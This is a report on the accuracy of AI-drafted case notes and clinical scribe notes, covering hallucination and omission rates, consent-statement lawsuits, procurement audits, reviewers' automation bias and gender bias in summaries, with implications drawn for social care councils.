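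A lawsuit in California concerns this kind of statement. On 26 November 2025, Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a large San Diego health system that had begun using Abridge, an AI scribe, that April. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Saucedo learned of the recording only when he read the notes of a July appointment. Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent* adds that the appointment was a routine physical and that the notes in his patient portal stated he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented". Saucedo alleges that nobody told him about the recording or asked for his agreement, which California law requires.

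The accounts differ on where the words came from. According to de Marco, the suit claims that Abridge inserted the statements automatically. In the passage quoted by Medscape Medical News, the complaint alleges that Sharp and its medical groups knew they had no reliable process for obtaining consent, but used "boilerplate language" recording that they had obtained it. If so, the sentence was fixed text, which health records contained long before generative AI, and a better language model would not have prevented it.

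These are allegations. Sharp declined to comment on the lawsuit, and Abridge did not respond to Medscape Medical News. Saucedo also alleges that the clinic apologised to him and acknowledged the recording. He estimates in the suit that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, but that figure does not measure how many notes contain a false statement about consent. He is seeking damages, correction of the records by Sharp, and a court order barring use of the tool without proper consent.

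The case appears to be unresolved. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* described it as still open after patients sued two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over the same tool, in a suit TechTarget dates to 8 April 2026. At the end of September, *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues, 2026) cited Saucedo's case as a reason to document consent accurately. It reported no ruling and noted that the allegations are not findings of liability.

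A default of "patient consented" has the same base-rate problem as "no concerns". *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when clinics had a standard way of notifying them, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. Where staff ask every patient, the default will almost always be right. But the refusal rate doesn't show how many patients were asked. The same article cites another study in which clinicians varied in how and when they informed patients, and many were unsure whether they needed consent. If a clinician forgets to ask, the default is wrong even if the patient would have agreed.

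Some people cannot give consent. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* points out that emergency patients may be confused or have a breathing tube. Social workers meet people with advanced dementia, for whom "consented" may be just as wrong. Others in the room may also need to consent. Sisson, in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, reports that UC San Diego Health requires verbal consent at each visit from the patient and everyone else in the room, as well as written consent once a year. A bare "consent obtained" does not show whether it covers anyone besides the patient, such as a visiting sister.

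The recording might have settled some disputes of this kind, but it may not be kept for long. Medscape Medical News reports that Sharp staff told Saucedo the supplier kept recordings for 30 days. Once the audio is deleted, the sentence in the note may be the only evidence that anyone asked the question. Patients may also have no right to a copy of the recording. AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports a ruling in Washington state, one of the first in the country, in which a judge treated audio from the examination room like handwritten notes.

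The safest course is to leave such statements out of the model's draft and let the worker enter them herself, since she is their only source.

### Letting the tool write "not discussed"

For the other fields, the direct remedy is to let the software leave them unanswered. Mr Ellis's draft would then have "not discussed" under alcohol and safeguarding, and the next worker would know to ask. Those words are better than a blank, which might also mean that the software failed or somebody deleted an entry. "Not mentioned in the recording" would be better still, because the worker may have raised the subject in the hallway after she stopped recording.

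This depends on the model following the instruction. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, provide some indirect evidence from medicine. They gave 45 made-up cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each model for a complete letter requesting an American insurer's approval for a treatment. They detected no invented clinical facts in the 135 letters. Many letters lacked billing codes or a request for a specific period of approval. The prompt supplied neither, and in those letters the models left them out instead of making them up.

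Nobody told the models to mark what was missing, so the experiment did not test the instruction that matters here. A letter also has no empty box for a billing code, whereas a care template has one for alcohol. When a letter leaves something out without marking it as missing, the reader has to notice the gap unaided. The scoring may also have favoured filling gaps, since it gave credit for a date and the physician's details, though the prompt as described contained neither.

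A council could test its own tool more directly by running transcripts with known gaps through the template, with and without an instruction to write "not discussed", and counting how many of the gaps the tool marks correctly. It should also count how often the tool writes "not discussed" about something that people did discuss. That error would hide real information, and a worker who has come to trust the phrase might not check it.

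Some people will object to the phrase even when it is accurate. The Alma therapist whose draft marked each treatment goal as not addressed considered the lines unwanted extra text. A dozen such lines make a note tedious to read and can make an ordinary session look like a failure. Maelisa McCaffrey, a psychologist who advises therapists on documentation, told ClearHealthCosts that a good note ties the session to the treatment goals, symptoms and diagnosis. A therapist who spent the hour on a client's bereavement may not want to send an insurer a list of goals she didn't reach. When the list is long, a single line at the end naming the subjects that did not come up would give the same information.

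Forms and payment rules are a harder obstacle. Some software will not accept a form with an empty required field. Funders and inspectors may treat a gap as work not done, so an agency that has to prove it assessed every risk has good reason to avoid gaps. In Abridge (2025), the announcement of the Sharp contract, the supplier promised "comprehensive, compliant, and billable documentation", and a Sharp doctor repeated an old saying: "If you didn't write it down, it didn't happen." He meant that doctors should get credit for all the work they do. But in a system that pays according to the record, whatever is written down also counts as having happened, which is why a default is so convenient.

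The objection has some force. An inspector is entitled to know whether the worker asked about safeguarding, and "not discussed" answers that question, though the answer may be uncomfortable. If every file has "no concerns", the inspector cannot tell which councils ask, and a payment based on a false entry raises separate legal problems. Where software requires an entry, the supplier could make "not discussed" one of the permitted choices, perhaps with a space for a reason such as "daughter present throughout", which would give the next worker more information than any default.

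Even when the tool marks fields "not discussed", staff may still fill them with default answers. A tired worker can type "no concerns" into six of these fields in under a minute, as people did before AI tools existed. It would help if she saw the gaps earlier. In the DAX Copilot pilot, the draft was usually ready less than a minute after the recording stopped. If a social care tool is as quick, she can check the gaps while she is still in Mr Ellis's kitchen, ask him about alcohol, and arrange another time to see him without his daughter.

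## How often drafts are wrong, and what the figures mean

Nobody seems to have published an independent error rate for AI-drafted notes in social care. Parker wrote in 2026 that the tools lacked independent, systematic evaluations, and that councils buying one had no detailed information on how the products compared for accuracy or bias. The nearest measurements come from medicine and the Home Office's asylum work, and they count different things.

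The UK government had a good chance to produce an error rate in 2025, when more than 400 people in 22 councils tried Minute, its transcription tool. That June, a parliamentarian asked it to publish the quality data from the trial. In a written answer, *Local Government*, the minister Clark (2025) promised a summary of the findings after the trial ended in July. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that some users halved their note-taking time, that transcribing a meeting cost 50p, and that councils rated their likelihood of recommending the tool at 8.5 out of 10. The report's key findings concern how councils worked together and approved the tool, and do not include an error rate.

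i.AI, which develops Minute, has measured the accuracy of another tool, Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations by theme. In one of several Consult evaluations listed on i.AI's *Insights* page, 125 reviewers checked the tool's work and left its suggested themes unchanged for 73% of responses. The list runs to June 2026 and includes no evaluation of Minute.

Minute's successor may eventually supply a figure for how often drafts are wrong. The housing and local government ministry (MHCLG) says in *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) that it will run continuous automated checks on transcription accuracy, summary quality and bias, and move away from periodic manual reviews. It has given no results so far, and housing officers will be the first to use the tool. An automated rate will mean little unless the ministry also publishes the judge's instructions, because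 the instructions made such a difference in *Beyond Literal Summarization*.

The evidence on Magic Notes' accuracy consists of staff accounts. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes a study that Beam, the tool's maker, commissioned from two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute. They analysed usage and feedback from 91 staff in three English councils between April and September 2024, and interviewed 11 people in depth. Staff complained of inaccuracies and assumptions in the summaries, some of which took a long time to correct. These complaints confirm that the problem was real in 2024, but nobody counted the errors.

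### Why councils measure time instead

According to CASCAIDr's summary of the Ada Lovelace study, councils mostly evaluate the tools by hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and waiting lists. Some add staff wellbeing or the quality of records as secondary measures. Many buy the tools to relieve a shortage of staff time, so they check whether the tools save time. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), mentions a manager who wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two.

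Time is also much easier to measure than errors. Staff can estimate their hours in a survey, and software can count meetings automatically, which is how the Ministry of Justice arrived at its 1.2 million. To get an error rate, somebody has to listen to each recording, compare the draft with it line by line and decide which differences count as errors. The council may have deleted the recording by then. In probation, *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription* credits the technology with "enhanced accuracy" but gives no figure.

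Hospitals have shown that errors in AI drafts can be counted without a large research team. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and assessed 356 of them, about one in 21. They looked for hallucinations, omissions, material that should have been left out, and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. A council could ask its social workers to do the same.

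### Counting sentences

The most detailed count of invented content comes from medicine. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta et al., 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. They marked 191 sentences (1.47%) as hallucinated and rated 44% of these as major, meaning that the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if it stayed in the note.

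To find omissions, they checked whether the note covered what the transcript contained. They found that the note left out 3.45% of the transcript's sentences, and rated about 17% of those omissions as major.

There were about nine omissions for every hallucinated sentence. The percentages make the gap look smaller, at a little over two to one, because they have different denominators. Omissions were 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 1,712, while hallucinations were counted as a share of the sentences in the notes, and the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes. Major omissions also outnumbered major hallucinations, by 286 to 84. A reviewer who worries only about inventions is looking for the rarer kind of error, though each invention is more likely to be serious.

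The totals combine 18 versions of the process, because the researchers were testing how changes to the prompt and workflow affected errors. In one comparison, a revised prompt cut major hallucinations from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. The fall in hallucinations could easily be due to chance. The fall in omissions is more convincing, and suggests that a council could get noticeably better notes from the same model by rewriting the prompt.

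All seven researchers list Tortus AI, a London company that makes a medical scribe, as an affiliation. That doesn't make their count wrong, and few independent teams have paid clinicians to read 13,000 sentences. But a supplier benefits from a low number, and this one is at the bottom of the published range. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives that range as 1.47% to 61.6% for medical summaries. Part of the spread must come from differences in the task, the model and the definition of a hallucination. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested their system on data from outside the institutions or patient groups used to develop it.

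### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose the AI scribes it approved for doctors, therapists and other health staff. Supply Ontario, the procurement agency, sent every bidder the same two simulated consultation recordings. Bidders ran the recordings through their own products and returned the notes for medical professionals to assess. The auditor reviewed the assessors' comments on the 20 approved products.

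Nine of the 20 products fabricated something. Some added steps to the treatment plan that nobody in the recording had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. The assessors also picked out the statement "no masses found", when masses had never come up, and a statement that the patient had anxiety. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. All 20 made at least one kind of error.

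The audit's text reports that 17 products missed key details about the patients' mental health, while a chart on the same page shows six with incomplete information. Both figures are right because 17 products missed such details in at least one of the two tests and six missed them in both. On that reading, 11 products failed once and six twice, so 23 of the 40 notes lacked something important about the patient's mental health.

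The fabrication figure, nine of 20, counts products. Each product wrote two notes, so between nine and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained something made up. The audit doesn't give enough detail to narrow this range.

The minister replied, correctly, that the errors arose in testing. None of these notes went into a patient's medical file, and two recordings are far too few to estimate how often the products go wrong in real clinics. But the test was also easy for the suppliers. They produced the notes on their own premises, unobserved. Although they signed a statement that the notes were unedited, the auditor points out that they could have run each recording several times, in which case they would presumably have sent the best result.

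The errors also had little effect on which products were approved. Accuracy of the notes carried 4% of the marks, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, and a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved. Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It accepted minimum scores for future purchases, though its reply mentions them in connection with security and privacy. It also agreed to find out whether scribes could require users to confirm that they had reviewed each note.

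*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a smaller comparison of six scribes for primary care, had a similar result. None was consistently free of errors and all six left something out, but the researchers still rated the notes of three as "excellent" and the other three as "good". A product counts as making omissions whether it makes one or 50, so all six could make omissions and still produce notes that most doctors would be happy to use.

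### Asylum summaries and insurance letters

The best official figure from outside medicine comes from pilots of a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to more than 50 pages. Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information (Home Office, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025).

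The tool summarised existing transcripts, so the errors arose in the summarising, not in any speech recognition by the tool. The evaluation doesn't state how many summaries there were, how the 9% divides between false statements and gaps, or how bad a summary had to be before the specialists removed it. If they kept summaries with minor errors, more than 9% had some error. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by a campaign group that opposes the tool, points out that nobody outside knows whether the bad summaries were concentrated in particular nationalities, languages or kinds of case.

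The evaluation also reports that 23% of surveyed users, about six of the 26 respondents, were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. Their doubts are understandable, since the summaries gave no references to the transcript, which made statements hard to check. The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions in a sample it reviewed, but those decision-makers had received only summaries that a specialist had already approved.

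The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. In a written parliamentary question, the minister was asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. He replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that the department was still setting out its arrangements for evaluation and feedback (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). He did not mention specialists checking each summary first. If that check ended with the pilot and the tool has not improved, about one summary in 11 now reaches a caseworker with a fault that would have disqualified it during the pilot.

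At the other extreme, Awan and Raza detected no clinical hallucinations in their 135 insurance letters. The main reason is probably that each model received the diagnosis with its code, the drug and dose, and the full list of earlier treatments with their results. It did not have to work out who was speaking or find the relevant facts in an hour of talk. Similarly, in social care, a tool that drafts a referral letter from an assessment the worker has already checked should invent less than one that drafts the assessment from a conversation.

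The zero count is also less certain than it looks. If 2.2% of such letters contained an invention, a sample of 135 would still contain none about one time in 20. A program first scored the letters by looking for the correct facts from each scenario, which is a poor way to detect an extra fact that doesn't belong there. A person then checked the letters line by line and corrected 62 scores, all upwards.

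### What 1.47% means for a whole note

Workers sign off notes, not sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, it has a 98.53% chance of not being. The chance that all 40 sentences of a note are free of hallucinations is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 55%. That leaves a 45% chance of at least one. (The Ontario figure of nine products in 20 is also 45%, but this is a coincidence.)

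The table repeats the calculation for notes of different lengths. The column for major hallucinations counts only the 44% that the clinicians rated as major.

| Length of note | Average number of hallucinated sentences | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one major one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sentences | 0.15 | 14% | 6% |
| 40 sentences | 0.59 | 45% | 23% |
| 100 sentences | 1.47 | 77% | 48% |

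A supplier could therefore advertise its notes as "98.5% free of hallucinations" even though nearly half of them contain at least one. Longer documents are more likely to contain a hallucination, and a full care assessment is much longer than the record of a phone call.

The percentages in the last two columns assume that errors are independent, meaning that a hallucination in one sentence doesn't make another more likely. This assumption is probably false. A noisy recording affects the whole note. Long pauses made Whisper invent text in the experiments by Koenecke and colleagues, and a speaker who pauses this way will do so throughout the visit. A language model also writes each sentence as a continuation of the note so far, so a fall it invents under "Mobility" may come up again under "Risks" and in the plan.

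When errors cluster like this, fewer notes are affected, but each affected note contains several errors. For example, if 1,000 notes of 40 sentences contain 588 hallucinated sentences in total, about 447 notes are affected if the errors are independent, but only 196 if they always occur three to a note. In theory, the number could be as high as 588, if no note had more than one. A template that forces a made-up answer into the same field every time would move the number toward 588.

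A social worker who signs off ten 40-sentence notes in a week should expect an average of about six hallucinated sentences among them, whether they are spread over six notes or packed into two. But if the errors cluster in the notes of people who speak with long pauses or struggle in English, a low average can hide a poor service for those people. An organisation would need to publish its error rates by group to rule this out.

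Averages also give every error the same weight. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera recorded simulated interviews about the medicines people take. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or 2%. Nine of the 46 were wrong dates of birth, which another record would probably expose. One was a prawn allergy entered as "nil known". That error could kill somebody, but it counts the same in the average as a wrong date of birth.

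### How notes written by people compare

Any error rate for AI drafts needs to be compared with the rate for notes people write themselves, because people also make mistakes and leave things out when they write from memory hours later. Nobody seems to have scored social workers' own notes and AI drafts of the same visits against recordings, so the comparison again has to come from medicine.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient service. In each pair, a clinician and an AI scribe wrote up the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher overall, with 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6. They did best on organisation and thoroughness, scoring more than half a point higher on each five-point scale. On accuracy they scored slightly lower, at 4.67 against 4.83. That gap amounts to about three points in total over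 18 notes, which could come from one strict assessor.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* found a clearer difference in favour of the doctors in the notes that accompany patients from the emergency department to a ward. Assessors gave the doctors' notes full marks for correctness in 136 of 150 ratings, and the model's notes in 98 of 150. The model's notes also scored lower for patient safety, with 4.06 out of 5 against 4.50. Unlike the AI notes in the outpatient study, they were slightly less complete than the doctors' notes.

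Scores of this kind depend on the assessors. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, two clinicians scored each note from 97 patient visits. They agreed closely in general medicine, but in cardiology their agreement was only moderate on six of the 11 criteria. The human notes used for comparison were also unusually good, because specialists wrote them for the research from recordings and transcripts, and a busy social worker writing up several visits would not produce notes of that quality.

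In both studies that report accuracy, the notes written by people contained fewer or less serious false statements. Their weakness is omissions, which *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. If the same holds in social care, a council that adopts these tools will get fuller records with more false detail. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how many of the false details workers remove before sign-off, and partly on how the record is used. A manager planning support may prefer the fuller note, but a court relying on a single sentence about a parent needs that sentence to be true.

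Pimenta and colleagues make the stronger claim that their best set-ups produced fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in human-written notes. But those studies used different clinicians, patients and definitions of an error, so the comparison is weak evidence. It would be more persuasive if the same clinicians had scored both kinds of note without knowing which was which.

### Which models the figures describe

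Most of these numbers are old. The journal received the paper by Pimenta and colleagues in August 2024, and the Home Office ran its asylum summary pilots between May and October of that year. Ontario's approved list took effect in April 2025, so the notes in its test are older, and the audit doesn't name the models behind the 20 products. The most recent model in the group is a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated September 2025, one of three that Awan and Raza tested. They chose mid-priced models because a small practice could more easily afford them.

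No published count of invented statements in case notes appears to exist for any model released in 2026. Newer models may well invent less, but it would be unwise to assume this of a particular product. The intensive care researchers found that different models produced noticeably different notes from the same prompt, so a supplier that switches to a newer model could improve some parts of the note and make others worse. A better language model also can't repair a sentence that the speech recogniser made up.

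Older models also stay in use. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing critical of the Home Office, that the asylum summary tool runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, although the department only put the tool into regular use in April 2026. A 2024 error rate may therefore still be a fair guide to some tools but badly out of date for others. A council can find out which applies by asking its supplier what model the tool uses now and whether anyone has measured its errors since the last change.

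## How well human reviewers catch the errors

An error in a draft does lasting damage only if the worker who signs the note misses it. A council therefore needs to know how often its staff catch errors as well as how often its tool makes them.

### The rule and the practice

The rule on who checks AI drafts varies little between councils. Oliver Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that the councils in the Ada Lovelace Institute's interview study held social workers responsible for checking and correcting drafts. Social workers accepted the extra work as part of their professional accountability. Stephen Morgan said that staff in Dumfries and Galloway must edit every note, which is stricter than most councils' rules.

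Practice varies widely because there is little agreement on what checking means. Some social workers told the institute that they spent two minutes reading for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the record. Others went through the draft line by line and lost all the time the tool had saved them. Parker reports that some spent hours.

A worker who spends two minutes reviewing a draft has to skim it and has no time to open the source. People read silently at roughly 240 words a minute, so they can read about 480 words in two minutes, but a note of 40 sentences with 18 words each has 720. An hour of conversation might come to 9,000 words, so just reading the transcript would take more than half an hour.

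Workers in the study felt confident of catching AI errors, so none of them said that any had ended up in their own records, but they worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' records. Both accounts could be accurate if careful workers were more likely to agree to an interview. However, workers can't report errors they missed. In a colleague's record, they notice errors such as a stranger's name or a passage about a cat, which look wrong even to somebody who wasn't at the visit. They would probably accept a false statement about a fall, so the interviews may well understate how many errors get through.

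At Morgan's council, first-line managers also check the records. He said this check is meant to ensure that records are personal to the child or family and don't look AI-written. A manager may catch a wrong name or a stock phrase this way, but she was not at the visit, and a note that sounds personal can still contain invented details. If staff edit mainly to remove the software's style, they also remove a clue that might have made a later reader suspicious.

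General practitioners seem to differ almost as much as social workers. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey, 141 UK GPs who used AI scribes answered questions about errors. Of these, 41% said they corrected nearly all documents, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Since 44% found errors in 10 to 30% of documents, many of those who correct nearly every document are presumably changing style as well as facts. The GPs who correct very little may have better tools or may be missing more errors, and a survey can't show which. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. More than a third said errors were more common with several patients or carers in the room, which is normal on a home visit.

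### Planted errors in messages to patients

The simplest way to measure how many errors reviewers miss is to plant errors in known places. Biro and colleagues did this in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington and gave them 18 messages from fictional patients, each with an AI-generated draft reply. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it.

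Four of the 18 drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the child. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts. Even so, 18 said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 15 considered them safe to use.

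Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A rule that staff must edit every note therefore doesn't guarantee that they find its errors. A supplier also can't measure accuracy by counting edits alone. HealthDay quotes a director at Abridge, the scribe company, as saying that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments after it releases a model. An error that nobody noticed would not show up in any of these.

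The two-thirds figure should not be applied directly to case notes. Most of the planted errors were bad medical advice, which a doctor can recognise only by thinking about the patient's symptoms or knowing the current guidance. A social worker checking whether a man mentioned two falls has an easier task, partly because she was there when he spoke. The doctors also knew that no real patient would suffer, which may have made them less careful. They may have known that somebody would examine their replies, which could have made them more careful.

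All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing their own replies. But a doctor writing from scratch would be unlikely to give vaccination advice she knew was outdated, so the draft introduced that risk.

### Reviewing AI scribe notes and case assessments

A similar experiment with scribe notes would be more useful to human services, but such evidence is hard to find. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that review protects the record only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review. They conclude that the published evidence covers neither condition, because evaluations of AI scribes have focused on time and workload. They propose giving medical trainees simulated appointments followed by notes with planted errors, which would teach them to review and also produce some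 of the missing data.

Doctors in earlier studies found errors in scribe notes when researchers asked them to look. The researchers counted those errors but hadn't planted any, so nobody knows what the doctors missed. There is even less evidence about therapists. Paul Boyer, the Kaiser Permanente psychotherapist, told HealthDay that he and his colleagues end up correcting the notes their scribe produces. His account shows that some therapists review the notes, but not how well they do it.

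*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of a medical model called AMIE, had more encouraging results. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified its hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. The hallucinations were often mild, such as assuming the patient's sex.

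The cardiologists may have done better than the primary-care doctors because they had something definite to check against. One complained that the model had reported a feature on a heart scan that was "not explicitly stated". A social worker makes the same kind of comparison when checking a draft against a transcript. But the 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed and reported. Specialists assessing a complex heart case also probably read more closely than a social worker finishing her fourth note of the afternoon.

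### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it has stronger experimental support than any other explanation for missed errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had chosen them, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

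| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half the ratings wrong, despite having the source image in front of them throughout. The experiment probably overstates the danger for factual details in case notes, because a mammogram is open to interpretation, whereas a reviewer can check whether a transcript mentions two falls. It is closer to judgements such as whether a mother "seemed disengaged", where the draft may sway an undecided worker.

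Fluent prose may make automation bias worse. A speech recogniser may turn an unclear name into obvious gibberish, but a language model describes an invented fall as smoothly as a real one. Raka and colleagues argue that people tend to accept a fluent note quickly and with little effort, while writing a note forces the author to weigh and order the facts. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the studies it covers tested the effect of fluent language directly. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, at least 13 of 20 doctors also missed a misspelt medicine name, so fluency can't be the whole explanation.

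A draft may also change what the worker remembers. Suppose she visits four people on Tuesday and reads the drafts on Wednesday. One states that Mr Ellis "became tearful when discussing his late wife". She remembers that he talked about his wife, and after reading the sentence she may picture him crying. If she does, checking the draft against her memory means checking it partly against itself. Experiments on eyewitnesses since the 1970s have found that misleading details people hear or read after an event can enter their memory of it. Raka and colleagues also cite the generation effect, the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only review it. Neither finding comes from research on AI drafts, so applying them here is an inference. If the inference is right, even line-by-line review is less effective for workers who rely on memory, such as those who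 dictated their notes.

The evidence on fatigue points in both directions. Biro and colleagues suggest that burnout and workload may explain the missed errors, but this is their interpretation of the result. Correcting drafts is also tiring in itself. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies added to doctors' editing. Boyer said that correcting a note felt like "too much work", and he worries that managers will schedule more patients because of the expected time savings. However, Raka and colleagues cite a pilot at Yale in which 47 trainees rated their mental workload at 56.3 before using a scribe and 43.3 after two months. Lower scores could mean that workers are less tired, and so might check more carefully, or that they feel less burdened because they check less.

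Because drafts are usually right, reviewers can also come to trust them too much. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, as in the medical count by Pimenta and colleagues, a reviewer reads an average of 68 sentences for each false one. If she misses half of the false ones, she notices one in every 136 sentences, or about one in every three or four notes of 40 sentences. Her own experience then gives her good reason to believe that the tool makes half as many errors as it does, and the more errors she misses, the more she trusts it.

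Biro and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that complacency increases as a system becomes more reliable and that 14 of their 18 drafts had no planted error. Dratsch and colleagues made their first ten suggestions correct to build the radiologists' trust. But neither team compared a reliable tool with an unreliable one, so their experiments don't show how much of the effect came from earlier good results.

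### How many errors remain after review

A simple formula gives the expected number of errors left in a signed note:

errors left = number of sentences × error rate × share of errors missed

If 1.47% of the sentences in a 40-sentence note are hallucinated and the reviewer misses half of them, an average of 0.294 hallucinated sentences will remain (40 × 0.0147 × 0.5). A worker who signs ten such notes should expect to leave in about three.

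The half is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the share for social workers. If they missed two thirds, as the primary-care doctors did, the result would be 0.39 per note. The calculation assumes that the medical error rate applies to the tool in question and that the reviewer adds no errors. It leaves out omissions and anything the speech recogniser invented before the summary began.

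The average share of errors missed can hide large differences between workers. Suppose half the staff check line by line and miss 10% of errors, while the other half skim and miss 90%. The average is still half, but the careful workers leave 0.06 errors per note and the skimmers leave 0.53, so the skimmers' clients have nine times as many false statements on file. A council that wants fewer errors would gain much more from changing how the skimmers review than from asking everybody to try a little harder.

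The formula also doesn't account for some errors being easier to miss than others. A reviewer is more likely to catch a stranger's name than a plausible account of low mood, so the errors left after review are probably harder to notice than the ones she removed. The next reader of the file will be even less likely to find them.

A more accurate tool improves signed records less than expected if reviewers become less alert. If a new model halved the error rate to 0.735%, but staff trusted it more and missed 80% of errors instead of 50%, the expected number left in each signed note would fall from 0.294 to 0.235. That is a drop of only a fifth, though the supplier could truthfully claim to have halved the tool's errors.

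### Bias that appears only across many notes

Some faults would escape even a reviewer who compared every sentence with the source. Parker gives the example of slight but persistent gender bias, which a social worker might find harder to spot than a plain inaccuracy. Each summary may be accurate, but the model tends to stress things for men that it plays down for women.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for gender bias using real adult social-care records from a London council, written between 2010 and 2020. The texts described older people's needs and came from their care assessments. Rickman used a language model to make a copy of each text with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman removed texts about domestic violence and those that would not make sense after the swap, such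 as those mentioning a mastectomy. A program then checked that the two versions matched in length, sentence by sentence. This left 617 pairs.

Four models summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5, included for comparison, were from 2019. Rickman counted how often words about health and other themes appeared in the summaries for each gender, and used two programs to score how positive or negative the language was. Since the paired texts described the same person in the same circumstances, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the summarising model.

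Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of these measures. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma's summaries used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. The word "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for a woman.

These differences are small in any one summary, but some of the pairs are striking. From one record, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone with a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". With the gender swapped, the summary became "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Another pair described the man as having delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and the woman as having "health complications". A reviewer who checked "health complications"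 against the full record could still approve it, because it is true.

A reviewer might restore the missing diagnoses if they seemed important, but would have no reason to connect the omission with the woman's gender. Even comparing a pair of summaries would not prove bias, since a model can word the same text differently for many reasons. Rickman found the pattern only by comparing hundreds of pairs.

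Most of the difference came from leaving things out. Rickman searched nearly 30,000 summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added one that was missing from the original. But the search covered only those terms and would not have detected an invented fall or a false statement about consent.

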